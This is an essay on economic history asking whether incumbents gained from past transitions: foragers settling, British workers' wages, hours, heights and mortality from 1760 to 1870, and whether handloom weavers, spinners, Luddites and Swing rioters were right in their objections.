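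Prehistoric foragers could not choose modern Western Europe, however. Their alternative was early farming, and Karnofsky guesses that foraging was better. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, he estimates that settled, unequal societies had roughly twice the violent death rate of nomadic, egalitarian ones, and notes that they also had rulers and often slaves. He could see no clear benefit for the average person early on. He says he could easily change his mind, for instance if many prehistoric foragers turned out to have lived in settled, unequal villages too.

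Settling reduced violence among some twentieth-century foragers and increased it among others. The Ache became much safer. Among the Ju/'hoansi, home-brewed beer arrived with the first store, and Lee reports frequent injuries and some deaths in drunken fights at the Namibian settlement. Finkel describes alcoholism, tuberculosis and more domestic violence among the Hadza of Mangola, where tourists pay to see hunting skills.

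Infanticide was rare among some of these peoples and common among others. The demographer Nancy Howell, who worked with the !Kung in the late 1960s, recorded six killings of newborns in 500 births. Among the Ache, the anthropologists Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado found that the killing of children was one of the main causes of death in the forest. Most parents everywhere want their children to live, so the end of such killings is a gain even for people who miss the forest, though the custom may have met the standards of the adults who followed it.

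Karnofsky also thinks women were badly off in foraging societies. In most foraging societies with systematic records, women could not be leaders and had little or no say in the band's affairs. People who have lived among the Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi describe women there as more independent. Finkel found that some of the loudest people in camp were women, that women often ended marriages, and that many who married into neighbouring peoples came back because they would not put up with bullying. Ju/'hoan women told Lee and a colleague that it was up to them whether to have sex with a man, while women from other Namibian peoples said they could do little if a partner refused to use a condom. Lee thinks this independence helps to explain why only an estimated 3 to 6% of Ju/'hoansi had HIV when national rates were 15 to 25%, though remoteness must have helped too.

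Both descriptions can be accurate. Karnofsky was asking about leadership, and the others about control over one's own marriage and body. Women who have that control can still suffer serious harm. Until recently, most Hadza women had undergone genital cutting. But for the question of whether to settle, how women's position changed matters more than where it started, and among the Ju/'hoansi it seems to have worsened at first. Men followed the herds, while women who had once walked far into the bush to gather food together stayed at home with the children. Some of their daughters later gained positions that hadn't existed before. Chu!ko N//auwe, the first girl from Dobe to reach high school, became the family planning educator at the district clinic.

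### Whose standards count within a band

People in the same camp often wanted different things. The custom of sharing helped Debe's relatives, but Debe lost his herd because of it. Sharing also helps the old, the sick and bad hunters. Finkel's companion Ngaola, about thirty and a poor shot, ate from his brother's kills like everyone else. A young man with wages to bring home had more reason to resent the custom. In 1968 a Ju/'hoan mine worker came back from months in Johannesburg in a fedora and sports jacket. Within three days his relatives were wearing almost everything he had bought, though Lee doesn't say whether the man minded.

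Women who brewed beer at the first store charged even close relatives full price for a cup, then shared their wild food with the same customers for free in the evening. They had found a way to both sell and share, but the arrangement also harmed parents at other waterholes, who were afraid to send their children to that village.

Foragers handled such disagreements by moving. Any Hadza can join another camp at any time, and people who quarrel usually separate. Those who loved the bush and those who feared it could each live as they preferred, as long as there was enough bush. Herds, fields, wells and schools tie people to one place and to whoever else lives there. By 1980, /Xashe's neighbours could no longer easily move away after an argument, though they were probably no more quarrelsome than in 1963.

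## Britain, 1760 to 1870: wages, working hours, heights and deaths

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the earliest of these transitions with extensive records of pay, prices and deaths from the time. In 1845 Friedrich Engels, a German textile manufacturer's son who later worked with Karl Marx, used such records to argue that mill owners were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Economic historians have argued ever since about how much workers gained, and when. Optimists think that workers' pay rose substantially after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, while pessimists think it rose little before the middle of the century.

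### Four estimates of one pay rise

The best-known pessimist estimate is from Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998). He reconstructed the real earnings of male and female manual workers from 1770 to 1870, then adjusted for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. On his figures, the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

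On the optimist side, Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, tracked the real wages of building workers. He found no trend before 1800 and a steep rise afterwards, and concluded that workers gained more from the Industrial Revolution than the owners of capital did.

Much of the disagreement is about prices. Suppose that wages rise by 12% while food and rent become 20% more expensive and cloth becomes 60% cheaper. A family that spends a tenth of its budget on cloth faces a 12% rise in the cost of living and gains nothing. A family that spends a quarter of its budget on cloth faces no rise, so it gains the full 12%. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), the economic historian Robert Allen compared Clark's and Feinstein's price indices item by item. He judged some of Clark's changes to be improvements and many to be mistakes. The index he built from the best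 parts of each was much closer to Feinstein's.

Another difficulty is that most wage series start from daily pay, and nobody knows exactly how many days a year people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal Wages?*, avoided this by using the pay of men on annual contracts. They argue that earlier estimates assumed too long a working year for the Middle Ages and too short a one for the Industrial Revolution.

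Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts the rival figures side by side for the same sixty years:

| | Growth, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Allen | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark (later version) | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 39% |

Even the highest of these estimates is only 0.6% a year. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher series, and for daily wages the lower estimates seem safer, because Allen checked the price data behind them. Humphries and Weisdorf may still be right that yearly incomes rose by a third, if men were working many more days.

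### Engels' pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, gave the slow decades their name. Engels' pause is the period of early British industrialisation in which output per worker grew much faster than real wages. Allen's headline comparison has two halves:

| | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840 to 1900 | +90% | +123% |

The worst period was 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year but the real wage, on Allen's figures, did not grow.

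Allen's explanation starts with the new machinery, which made capital more valuable. Mills, engines and houses for mill workers all cost money, and in his model the savings to pay for them come only from profits and rents, so capital was scarce. The rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth, while capital per worker and wages hardly grew. Owners reinvested their profits, and once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose along with output. In this account, the transition generations had little wage growth while profits funded the investment that enriched later residents, and they had no say in it.

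Other historians blame the pause in wage growth on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars, and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen thinks these were incidental, because his model reproduces the pause and the recovery without them.

Crafts disputes both the size of the gap and its meaning. He recalculated the growth in output per worker using Allen's own method and got 39% instead of 46%. With newer national accounts, he then compared output with two versions of the real wage. Real consumption earnings measure pay by what workers buy, and real product wages measure it by what the economy makes:

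| Rise since 1770 | Output per worker | Real consumption earnings | Real product wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1800 | 14% | 9% | 4% |
| By 1820 | 16% | 12% | 12% |
| By 1830 | 25% | 14% | 24% |
| By 1840 | 44% | 27% | 40% |
| By 1850 | 54% | 49% | 65% |
| By 1860 | 64% | 55% | 67% |

The last two columns differ because manufactured goods became cheaper relative to food and rent. For example, if a mill hand earns 10 shillings a week and the price of the cloth her employer sells falls from a shilling a yard to eightpence, the employer has to sell 15 yards to cover her wage instead of 10. If the price of bread has not changed, her wage buys no more bread than before.

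That is how workers' share of national income could hold steady while their living standards lagged. Crafts puts the share at 55.8% in 1800 and 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4%. Profits did take a growing share, but on Crafts's figures the gain came out of landlords' share. His comparison weakens the claim that industrialists grew rich at their workers' expense. It does much less to show that workers' lives were better than thought, because their living standards depended on what their wages could buy. By that measure, pay in 1830 was only 14% higher than in 1770.

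### Population and the wages that might have been

The newest revision of this argument puts the blame on population. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity back to 1250. Their simplest model of the real wage W is

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z ÷ L)^α

where A is productivity, Z the fixed amount of land, L the number of workers, and α measures how much output depends on land. More workers on the same land means a lower wage unless productivity rises to compensate. If α were 0.5, a doubling of the population would cut wages by 29%. If α were 0.25, the cut would be 16%. Steam power made the economy less dependent on land, so α fell as industry grew and each extra worker depressed wages less.

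England's population roughly doubled between 1801 and 1851. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that rapid population growth held wages back, not capital taking most of the gains. However, they use Clark's wage data, in which wages stagnate in the eighteenth century and rise sharply after 1800. The stagnation they explain therefore largely comes before the decades Allen was trying to explain, and both explanations could be partly right.

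If population growth was the main cause, the right comparison may be with an England that had the extra people but not the industry. Crafts reckons that before industrialisation the economy could support population growth of a little under 0.5% a year without wages falling. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13% a year, which left about 35% more people than that limit allowed. Based on earlier experience, wages should have fallen by about a quarter, but they rose by about a tenth. Crafts and Mills (2023), in *Considering the counterfactual*, simulate the same population shock without the Industrial Revolution and find that the effect on wages would have been catastrophic.

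This is a strong argument that industry prevented something worse, provided that the population would have grown as much anyway. Crafts and Mills treat much of the population growth as coming from outside the economy. If some of it happened because wages let young people marry earlier, industry caused part of the problem it solved. The argument also has little to do with how people at the time judged their own lives. A labourer in 1820 could compare his pay with his father's, but he could not know what he would have earned if England had not industrialised.

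### From a wage to a family's living

Feinstein's adjustments can turn a respectable pay rise into a small one. Here is how this works for a family that moves from a village to a town, with invented numbers and all money in constant prices:

| | 1780s | 1850s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weekly wage | 10.00s | 13.00s | 30% |
| After weeks without work (4%, then 8%) | 9.60s | 11.96s | 25% |
| After 0.60s extra rent for the same size of house | 9.60s | 11.36s | 18% |
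| Per adult, counting each child as part of an adult (3.2, then 3.4) | 3.00s | 3.34s | 11% |

None of the steps is large, but together they remove almost two-thirds of the gain. Averages also count higher town wages as progress, though those wages may partly compensate for town rents, smoke and disease.

The last step, dividing by the number of people to feed, is debatable. It is a fair way to measure how well people ate, but it doesn't reliably show whether the parents thought themselves better off, because they may have wanted the extra child.

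Male wage series leave out what wives and children earned. In 1992 Sara Horrell and Jane Humphries collected well over a thousand household budgets from between 1787 and 1865 and found that family incomes on the whole grew more slowly than men's earnings. Hand spinning had been the most common paid work for married women until machines took it over from the 1780s. For example, a husband earning 10 shillings and a wife earning 2s 6d from spinning would have had 12s 6d together. If his pay rose by 12% and her spinning disappeared, their income would have fallen by about a tenth, to 11s 2d. The fall in Shaw-Taylor's estimates of women's employment between 1760 and 1851 suggests that many families were in this position.

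Horrell, Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf have since extended this work back to the thirteenth century. They follow families through their life cycle and analyse those broken up by death or desertion separately from those that stayed together. This matters for judging the transition because men's wages don't show how a widow with four children fared. The loss of spinning could leave her without any paid work she could do at home.

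Textile mills hired many children, whose earnings could make up for lost household income. That kept some families fed, but it makes a family's income a worse guide to its welfare. If income is steady because an eight-year-old has started work, the child is worse off.

### The lost Mondays

Employers rarely recorded hours in the eighteenth century, but court witnesses often mentioned what they were doing when a crime took place. If half of the witnesses who described a Monday morning were at work, then probably about half of working people were. Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, applied this method to six sets of testimony from London and the north of England between 1760 and 1830. In his book on the subject, he used more than 2,800 witnesses and estimated that annual working hours had risen by about 20% by the 1830s.

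The working day hardly changed. It ran from about seven in the morning to seven in the evening, or some eleven hours without meals. But workers lost St Monday, the custom of taking Monday off, along with many religious and political holidays. Gallardo Albarrán (2022), in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, gives a larger increase in hours, from roughly 2,500 a year to 3,200. At eleven hours a day, that is a rise from 227 working days to 291. Giving up every Monday and a dozen holidays would add about 64 days, leaving a man some 22 free days a year besides Sundays.

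By those figures, men averaged about 62 hours of paid work a week over the year. Agta adults worked about 55 hours a week in total, including chores and childcare.

Voth's samples include many more observations from London than from the north, and few farm workers. Women make up less than a quarter of the witnesses in every set, so the samples are of little use for measuring how women's work changed. The direction of the change for men is fairly well established, because the same Monday pattern appears in different places.

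The extra days may explain part of the disagreement about wages. If yearly income rose by 35%, as Humphries and Weisdorf estimate, and hours rose by 20%, then pay per hour rose by 12.5%, almost exactly Feinstein's figure. The match is partly luck, since much of the increase in hours in London came before 1780. But the pessimists can be right about how much a day's pay bought even if Humphries and Weisdorf are right about yearly income.

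It is much harder to tell whether men gave up their Mondays willingly. Humphries and Weisdorf describe an "industrious revolution", in which families worked more to buy things such as tea, sugar and better clothes. This could be true of some families. Londoners were already working more before 1800, in a city with few factories, so factory discipline can't have been the main cause there. But daily pay barely rose in those decades, while food became more expensive and families grew, so men who worked more days probably needed the money. Voth concludes that the modest gains in consumption must be weighed against the lost leisure, and that this strengthens the pessimists' case.

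### Soldiers' heights

Army recruiters measured the men who enlisted, which gives historians many thousands of heights from a period when nobody measured the general population. In a large 1990 study of these records, Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found that heights rose among men born from the mid-eighteenth century until about the 1820s, then fell among those born over the next few decades. The economic historian John Komlos interpreted similar records differently and found that heights were already falling in the late eighteenth century.

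Historians disagree about the trend in heights partly because the army turned away short men and changed its minimum height according to how badly it needed soldiers. They have to estimate how many short men are missing from the records, and different methods give different trends.

The later fall in height is harder to explain, because children born in the 1830s and 1840s grew up when wages were at last rising. If the fall is real, these children ate worse or were ill more often even though their fathers earned more.

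In 2017 Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz argued that falls of this kind may come from changes in who enlisted. Britain's army consisted of volunteers. When civilian jobs are plentiful and well paid, fewer strong and healthy men enlist, so a larger share of recruits comes from the poorest families. Suppose a town has two groups of young men, one averaging 172 cm and the other 166 cm. In hard times, 20 from each group enlist and the recruits average 169 cm. When times improve, 20 still enlist from the shorter group but only five from the taller one, and the average drops to 167.2 cm even though nobody in the town has become shorter.

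They also proposed checking whether grown men born in the same year had the same average height whichever year they enlisted. If those who joined in a boom were shorter than those who joined in a slump, the recruits are not a fair sample. Several samples failed this test, and falling heights showed up mainly in records of volunteers, prisoners and other selected groups.

Most of their evidence is American, and the American case is still unsettled. In 2019 Ariell Zimran corrected American army records for this kind of selection and still found that men born around 1860 were more than a centimetre shorter than those born in the early 1830s. British army heights are weak evidence by themselves. A real decline in height among British children born after 1830 is plausible mainly because death records point the same way.

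### Deaths in the towns

Life expectancy at birth in England rose by about five years between 1760 and 1800, according to Gallardo Albarrán. It then stayed at around 40 until the middle of the nineteenth century. That was higher than the 34 years of the Hadza or of eighteenth-century Sweden, but it is odd that life expectancy stopped rising just as wages began to rise.

The new industrial towns are the usual explanation. In 1998 Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated life expectancy in British cities of more than 100,000 people, excluding London. It fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s and was 30 in the 1840s. It recovered to 34 in the 1850s and 1860s, and clearly passed its 1820s level only in the 1870s, when it reached 38. A child born in one of these cities in the 1830s could expect to live about ten years less than the average English child, and several years less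 than a child born in a Hadza camp.

The national average hides part of this because people were moving to the towns. Suppose life expectancy rises from 43 to 45 in the countryside and from 30 to 33 in the towns, while the share of people living in towns goes from a fifth to a half. The national figure falls from 40.4 to 39, although both places have become healthier. This shift could explain some of the stagnation after 1800. Szreter and Mooney argue that the cities themselves also became more dangerous, at least for a generation.

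Romola Davenport re-examined this in 2020, comparing British cities with towns in Europe and America and with some rural populations. She agrees that death rates rose in the second quarter of the nineteenth century, but finds that they also rose in places with no new industry. Most of the increase was among children aged one to four. Mortality stayed higher from about 1830 to about 1870, roughly when scarlet fever became much deadlier and then milder again. She concludes that the worsening was more widespread than Szreter and Mooney had thought, but less severe and less concentrated in one or two decades.

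Szreter and Mooney's earliest figures are their weakest, because England only began registering deaths nationally in 1837 and estimates for earlier years depend on a few places. Davenport's account is therefore a better guide to change over time. By that account, factories and mill towns deserve less blame for the deaths of the 1830s. There was still a large and lasting difference in death rates between town and country, but it existed in older cities without industry too. Industry contributed by bringing far more families into crowded towns before anyone had built the sewers and clean water supplies to make them safe.

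Parents moved to the towns anyway, usually for higher wages. They probably knew that towns were unhealthy, but hardly anyone in 1830 understood how cholera or typhoid spread, and nobody could have foreseen a deadlier strain of scarlet fever. Most of the extra deaths were of small children, not of the adults who had decided to move.

### Adding it all up

With pay rising slowly, hours rising quickly and health improving and then stalling, the verdict depends on how much weight each one gets. Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong (2021), in *Optimism or pessimism?*, combined income, life expectancy, working time and inequality into one index. They adapted a method that the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow had devised for comparing countries. In its simplest form, Jones and Klenow's measure is

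welfare = years of life × (value of being alive + log of consumption + value of free time − ½ × variance of log consumption)

The logarithm means that an extra shilling matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so inequality counts as a loss. Economists then express the result as the extra consumption somebody in 1760 would have needed to be as well off as somebody in 1850.

Average welfare was 22% higher in 1850 than in 1760, but it fell before it rose. It declined by about 0.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, because longer hours, rising inequality and lower real wages outweighed a five-year gain in life expectancy. It then grew by almost 0.7% a year until 1850. If that growth had been steady, average welfare would have returned to its 1760 level by about 1818, but wages rose mainly after 1830, so the real date was probably later. Output per person improved more than welfare, rising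 slightly by 1800 and by a larger amount by 1850.

The index's fall before 1800 is its least certain part. Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong use a wage series that falls by almost 0.3% a year in that period, while Allen's grows by 0.39% a year and Clark's shows no trend. In this kind of formula, a percentage point of consumption growth adds about a percentage point to welfare growth, so the index would be roughly flat between 1760 and 1800 with Clark's wages and would rise by about 0.4% a year with Allen's. Whether incumbents were worse off in 1800 than in 1760 depends on which wage series is right, and none is reliable enough to settle the question.

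The index also depends on the value it places on being alive. Over the whole period, better health added more to the index than higher wages did, so a lower value would shrink the gain. Jones and Klenow based their figure on how much modern Americans value their lives, and an English labourer in 1800 might have weighed extra years of life against more food quite differently. The index leaves out schooling, pollution and what it was like to work in a factory. Gallardo Albarrán suspects that including them would not change the main conclusion that workers' lives did not improve drastically until after 1850.

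### When families were clearly better off

Pay improved before working hours or child mortality did. On Crafts's figures, real consumption earnings grew by 30% between 1830 and 1850, more than twice as much as in the previous sixty years. By 1850, a family with steady work outside the declining trades was probably eating better than its grandparents had. But the handloom weavers had been ruined by then, working hours were still long, and small children in the big cities were dying at least as often as in the 1820s.

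A safer date for when ordinary families were clearly better off, in most of the ways they cared about, is about 1870. By then real wages had been growing by 1.6% a year for a decade, slightly faster than output, and life expectancy in the large cities had risen past its level of fifty years earlier. But 1870 was 110 years after 1760, or about four generations. Someone who trusts Clark's wage estimates and cares mainly about pay could put the date in the 1830s, after two or three generations. A date before 1820 is hard to defend on any of the evidence.

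A boy born in 1780 who started work at ten would have seen average real earnings rise by less than 5% by the time he was fifty. A grandson born in 1850 would have seen average real wages nearly double between the same ages.

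## Handloom weavers and machine breakers: were the objectors right?

By about 1870 most British families were clearly better off than their great-grandparents had been, but machines had destroyed several trades. People in those trades had objected from the start, and their petitions, letters and songs contain definite predictions. Most of the objectors were incumbents, so we can use their predictions to test how well incumbents foresee the effects of a transition.

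### Four trades and five kinds of claim

Framework knitters made stockings and lace on hand-worked frames in the villages of the East Midlands and usually rented the frame from the merchant who bought their work. Croppers in Yorkshire finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears. Handloom weavers, most of them in Lancashire, wove cotton at home from yarn that merchants supplied.

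Hand spinners made the yarn before the mills did. Almost all were women and children, and they far outnumbered workers in the other three trades combined. Schneider estimates that there were about 700,000 of them around 1770, or 8% of the British population (*A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article).

The Luddites were knitters, croppers and weavers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816 in the name of an imaginary General Ludd. Their claims, and those of earlier objectors, fall into five kinds:

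| Kind of claim | Example | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Their own pay | A Luddite song threatened only wide frames and employers who cut the "old prices" | Right |
| Their trade's survival | Leeds wool workers reckoned in 1786 that each new machine put twelve men out of work | Right, though some trades took decades to die |
| Quality | Knitters declared in January 1812 that some frames made goods in a "fraudulent and deceitful manner" | Partly right about the goods, wrong about sales |
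| The nation's prosperity | The Leeds workers expected depopulation and the loss of trade | Wrong |
| Justice | Cotton spinners complained in 1780 that the new patent machines were "generally in the Hands of the Rich" | Not a forecast, but the facts behind it were mostly right |

The spinners' complaint appears in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). They accepted the jenny, a small spinning machine that fitted into a cottage and that poor families could own, but objected to the patent machines, which worked only in factories.

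### What happened to weavers' pay

Cotton weaving paid badly before the mills. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage, according to Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017). Spinning machines then produced so much cheap yarn that merchants had to compete for weavers, who earned on average about a third more than building labourers between 1793 and 1817. The high pay that weavers later defended came from a boom created by machines that were putting women out of work.

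The boom ended badly, as these figures from Allen show. The pay column comes from a series by the statistician George Wood, which Acemoglu and Johnson use.

| | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cotton cloth woven by power | Weavers' weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% | 20s 0d |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% | 8s 3d |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% | 6s 3d (in 1830) |
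| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% | |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% | |

Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1835 that a weaver's weekly earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers were asking for help, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson point out that people with no sympathy for them described the same poverty. Weavers also reportedly went from working four days a week in the boom to six days of 14 to 16 hours by the 1830s. By the middle of the century building labourers earned three or four times as much as weavers did.

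Weavers were therefore right about their pay, but the power loom cannot explain most of the early fall. By 1820 their pay had dropped by almost 60%, when power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth. The number of weavers had grown by 56,000 in fourteen years. The trade was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and peace in 1815 brought soldiers home looking for work. Allen dates the collapse to the 1820s, when the power loom was spreading fast, but in Wood's series most of the fall came earlier.

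Weavers' pay was also very sensitive to the price of cloth, because a weaver received whatever was left after the other costs:

weekly pay = (price of a piece − yarn − merchant's costs) × pieces woven per week

A good weaver made about 2.1 pieces a week of a standard cloth for printing. Allen estimates that a piece sold for 300 pence during the boom and would have sold for 245, or 18% less, if weavers had still earned 70% of a labourer's wage. The lower price would have cost a weaver about 116 pence a week, almost half of the 240 pence (20 shillings) that weavers averaged in 1806.

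Allen argues that handloom weavers' high pay also made the power loom profitable sooner. The power loom that William Horrocks patented in 1802 averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, compared with 65 for a good handloom weaver. It could compete because women worked it for 12 to 14 hours a day at lower pay, and because a separate machine prepared the thread, so one woman could mind two looms. At boom prices, a power loom needed only 33 passes a minute to cover its costs. If handloom weavers had earned their old pay, it would have needed about 70, a speed power looms did not reach until about 1820.

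Evidence from Ulster supports this account. Linen weavers there earned about a shilling a day, and manufacturers kept using handlooms in the 1840s, although the cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave linen. They began switching to power looms in the 1850s, after the Famine had reduced the number of workers and raised wages.

### Why weavers stayed

Cotton factory workers earned about 10s 4d a week in 1820, a quarter more than handloom weavers earned. Some historians infer that weavers stayed at home because they valued their independence. The historian E. P. Thompson described families who worked together around the looms, talked and sang, ate when they chose, and saw mill work as a step down to being servants.

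This was probably part of the reason, but pay and the number of factory jobs alone would have kept most of them where they were. In 1820 power-loom factories employed about 11,000 people, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers, and mill owners preferred women and children. We can't use the pay gap of about two shillings a week to measure how much weavers valued independence, because there were no factory jobs for most of them.

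### Hand spinners

Hand spinners lost their trade sooner and more completely. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century. It took 2,000 hours with the machines of 1780 and 300 by about 1795.

To find out what happened to the women, Schneider compared the writer Arthur Young's travel reports from around 1770 with the answers that 1,563 parishes gave to the Poor Law Commission in the 1830s. In the places that appear in both sources, Young found work for women almost everywhere, and spinning in more than 40% of them. By the 1830s, none of these places reported spinning, and half reported little or irregular work for women. Across all the parishes that replied, 14% had no work for women.

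The comparison is imperfect, because parish officials were describing their own districts, often with the cost of poor relief in mind, and farms also needed fewer women by then. But officials in several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. The new textile factories couldn't have replaced the lost work, because in 1851 they employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

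The earlier historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, believed that weaving soon absorbed anyone displaced by spinning machines, which would explain why attacks on these machines stopped after 1779. This is plausible for Lancashire, where a spinner's husband could earn good money at the loom for the next thirty years, so the rioters of 1779 may have been too pessimistic about their own families. The Hammonds' explanation doesn't fit Suffolk or the Cotswolds, where spinning disappeared and no weaving boom followed.

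How much a family lost depends on what spinners had earned, which historians still dispute. Allen thinks spinners' high pay gave inventors a reason to mechanise. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), used records of wages and output to argue that spinning was badly paid and that pay did not rise much before the machines arrived. Allen (2020), in *Spinning their wheels*, replied that their data show little about the incentive to mechanise. Humphries and Schneider answered that he had quietly dropped his own highest figure, 12 pence a day.

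If spinning paid little, losing the work would mean losing fewer shillings, but the loss could still hurt badly. In *Stranded spinsters* (2018), Humphries and Schneider explain that spinning filled the months without farm work and supplemented labourers' low pay. It also let some single women live independently.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers made the same objection in 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from the husk, provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. From August, labourers and village craftsmen burned ricks and barns, attacked officials and broke threshing machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Some of their threatening letters carried the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing.

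Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning threshing machines, added official farming surveys, and matched the results to 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

Farmers may have avoided the machines where they feared riots, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil. Early machines threshed only wheat profitably, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to their labourers' temper. A parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.033 fewer recorded machines than one with none, and 0.214 fewer riots, so

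extra riots per recorded machine = 0.214 ÷ 0.033 ≈ 6.5

The estimate of 6.5 extra riots per machine has a margin of error from about 3 to 10. It is probably too high, because the advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements for one. If about one machine in nine was advertised, each actual machine led to roughly 0.7 extra riots. The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines. This is reasonable because parishes with clay and light soils had similar occupations, poor relief and earlier unrest, but wheat farms may have left men idle in winter for other reasons too.

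The labourers were right about the loss of winter work. Caprettini and Voth report winter unemployment of 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. Both figures are below their average for all parishes (12.8%), which suggests that they are the rise in unemployment from summer to winter.

They also found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, and stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. This suggests that labourers objected most where they had no other way to make a living.

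### Quality and the nation's prosperity

The knitters' main complaint about quality was "cut-ups". Merchants had wide pieces of fabric knitted, cut to shape and sewn into stockings, which came apart more easily than stockings shaped on the frame. The knitters thought these shoddy goods would ruin the trade's reputation. Yet customers kept buying cheap stockings, and the number of frames rose from about 30,000 in 1812 to 48,000 in 1844, though knitters remained very poor.

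The complaint about quality has less support in cotton. Power looms at first made only coarse cloth, but by 1820 they also wove the standard printing cloth that handloom weavers made, with the same number of threads per inch.

The forecasts of national ruin were wrong. The Leeds workers had predicted depopulation, but Leeds grew from 53,000 people in 1801 to 123,000 in 1831. Cotton goods rose from 6% of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42% thirty years later. The forecasts would have been less wrong if they had been only about workers, since average real wages hardly rose before the 1830s.

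Many economists had seen displaced spinners find work in weaving, and they wrongly expected every new machine to be as painless. Acemoglu and Johnson explain that spinning machines created more work at the next stage, weaving, which people still did by hand. When power looms arrived, machines already did most of the spinning, so cheaper cloth created few new jobs at other stages of production. Employers hire according to how much one more worker would add to output, and a machine that takes over a whole task can reduce that amount even as it raises average output per worker.

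The weavers recognised that machines could hurt workers before David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, did. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main work in which he wrote that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress changed his mind, though no document proves it.

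### How Parliament responded

The objectors mostly asked for regulation before they turned to violence. In 1780 a parliamentary committee looked into the spinners' distress in Lancashire, but the government did nothing. The croppers asked Parliament to enforce a Tudor law against the gig mill, a machine that raised the surface of cloth. Parliament suspended the old woollen laws in 1803 and repealed them in 1809. By the croppers' own count, only 763 of 3,378 were in full work by 1817.

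In 1808 the cotton weavers asked for a legal minimum wage. George Rose, a government minister, introduced a bill, but the Commons was so hostile that he withdrew it. A Commons committee called the idea "wholly inadmissible in principle". Allen's figures give the refusal some support, because a wage fixed near the boom level would have made existing power looms profitable at once, encouraging mill owners to install them. But Parliament could still have compensated the weavers, and it did not.

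In early 1812 Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act, which raised the maximum penalty for breaking a stocking frame from 14 years' transportation to death. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords and blamed the violence on extreme poverty. That year the Commons also passed a bill against some abuses in the knitting trade, but the Lords rejected it. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men, three of them for murdering a mill owner. Judges passed 252 death sentences after the Swing riots, though the government commuted most of them.

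The Luddites' complaint that the rules favoured their employers was largely accurate. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. The law banned workers from combining to raise wages until 1824, while factory owners could agree among themselves not to hire anyone who had left another mill. The writer of one Yorkshire letter to a machine owner demanded a law against "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality" and said that petitioning had failed. Cheaper cloth for millions may have been reason enough not to ban the machines, despite the ruin of 240,000 weavers, but the weavers had no vote on the matter.

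### The objectors' children

The Leeds wool workers of 1786 asked what trade they could now apprentice their children to. They also considered retraining but worried that "another machine may arise, which may take away that business also". Another machine did take away the trade of the Lancashire weavers of the 1790s, many of whom were former spinners.

Many weavers' children went into the mills, where women and children made up most of the early workforce. Historians can't easily follow them as adults, because British censuses did not list everyone by name until 1841. Later evidence suggests that such work was hard to escape. *Like Father Like Son*, a study of England between 1851 and 1911, warns that errors in matching people between censuses can make sons look much more mobile than they were.

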